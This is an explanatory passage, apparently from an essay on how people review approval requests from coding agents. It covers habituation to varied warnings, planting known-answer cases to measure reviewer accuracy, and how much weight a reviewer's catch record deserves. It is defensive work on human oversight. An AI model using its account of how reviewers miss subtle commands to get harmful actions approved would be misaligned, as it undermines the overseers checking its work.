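People may get used to approval requests more slowly if the requests vary in appearance. In a three-week field experiment, Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) showed people permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. The experiment did not include coding agents, which can produce more requests in an afternoon than a phone does in weeks.

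Designers can also measure reviewers' accuracy by planting cases with known answers, as Anthropic did. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Planted cases also make real ones less surprising, which may help reviewers find them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 30% of targets when 1% of the images contained one, but 7% when half did.

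A developer can judge how much weight a reviewer's approvals deserve from her record on planted cases, but not from her approval rate alone. A reliable record takes time to build. If a reviewer catches 14% of planted commands, an estimate of her catch rate based on 20 of them would typically be off by about eight percentage points. The cases must also resemble the mistakes the agent actually makes, because a reviewer who always stops a command to delete a disk may still approve a script with a subtle security hole.
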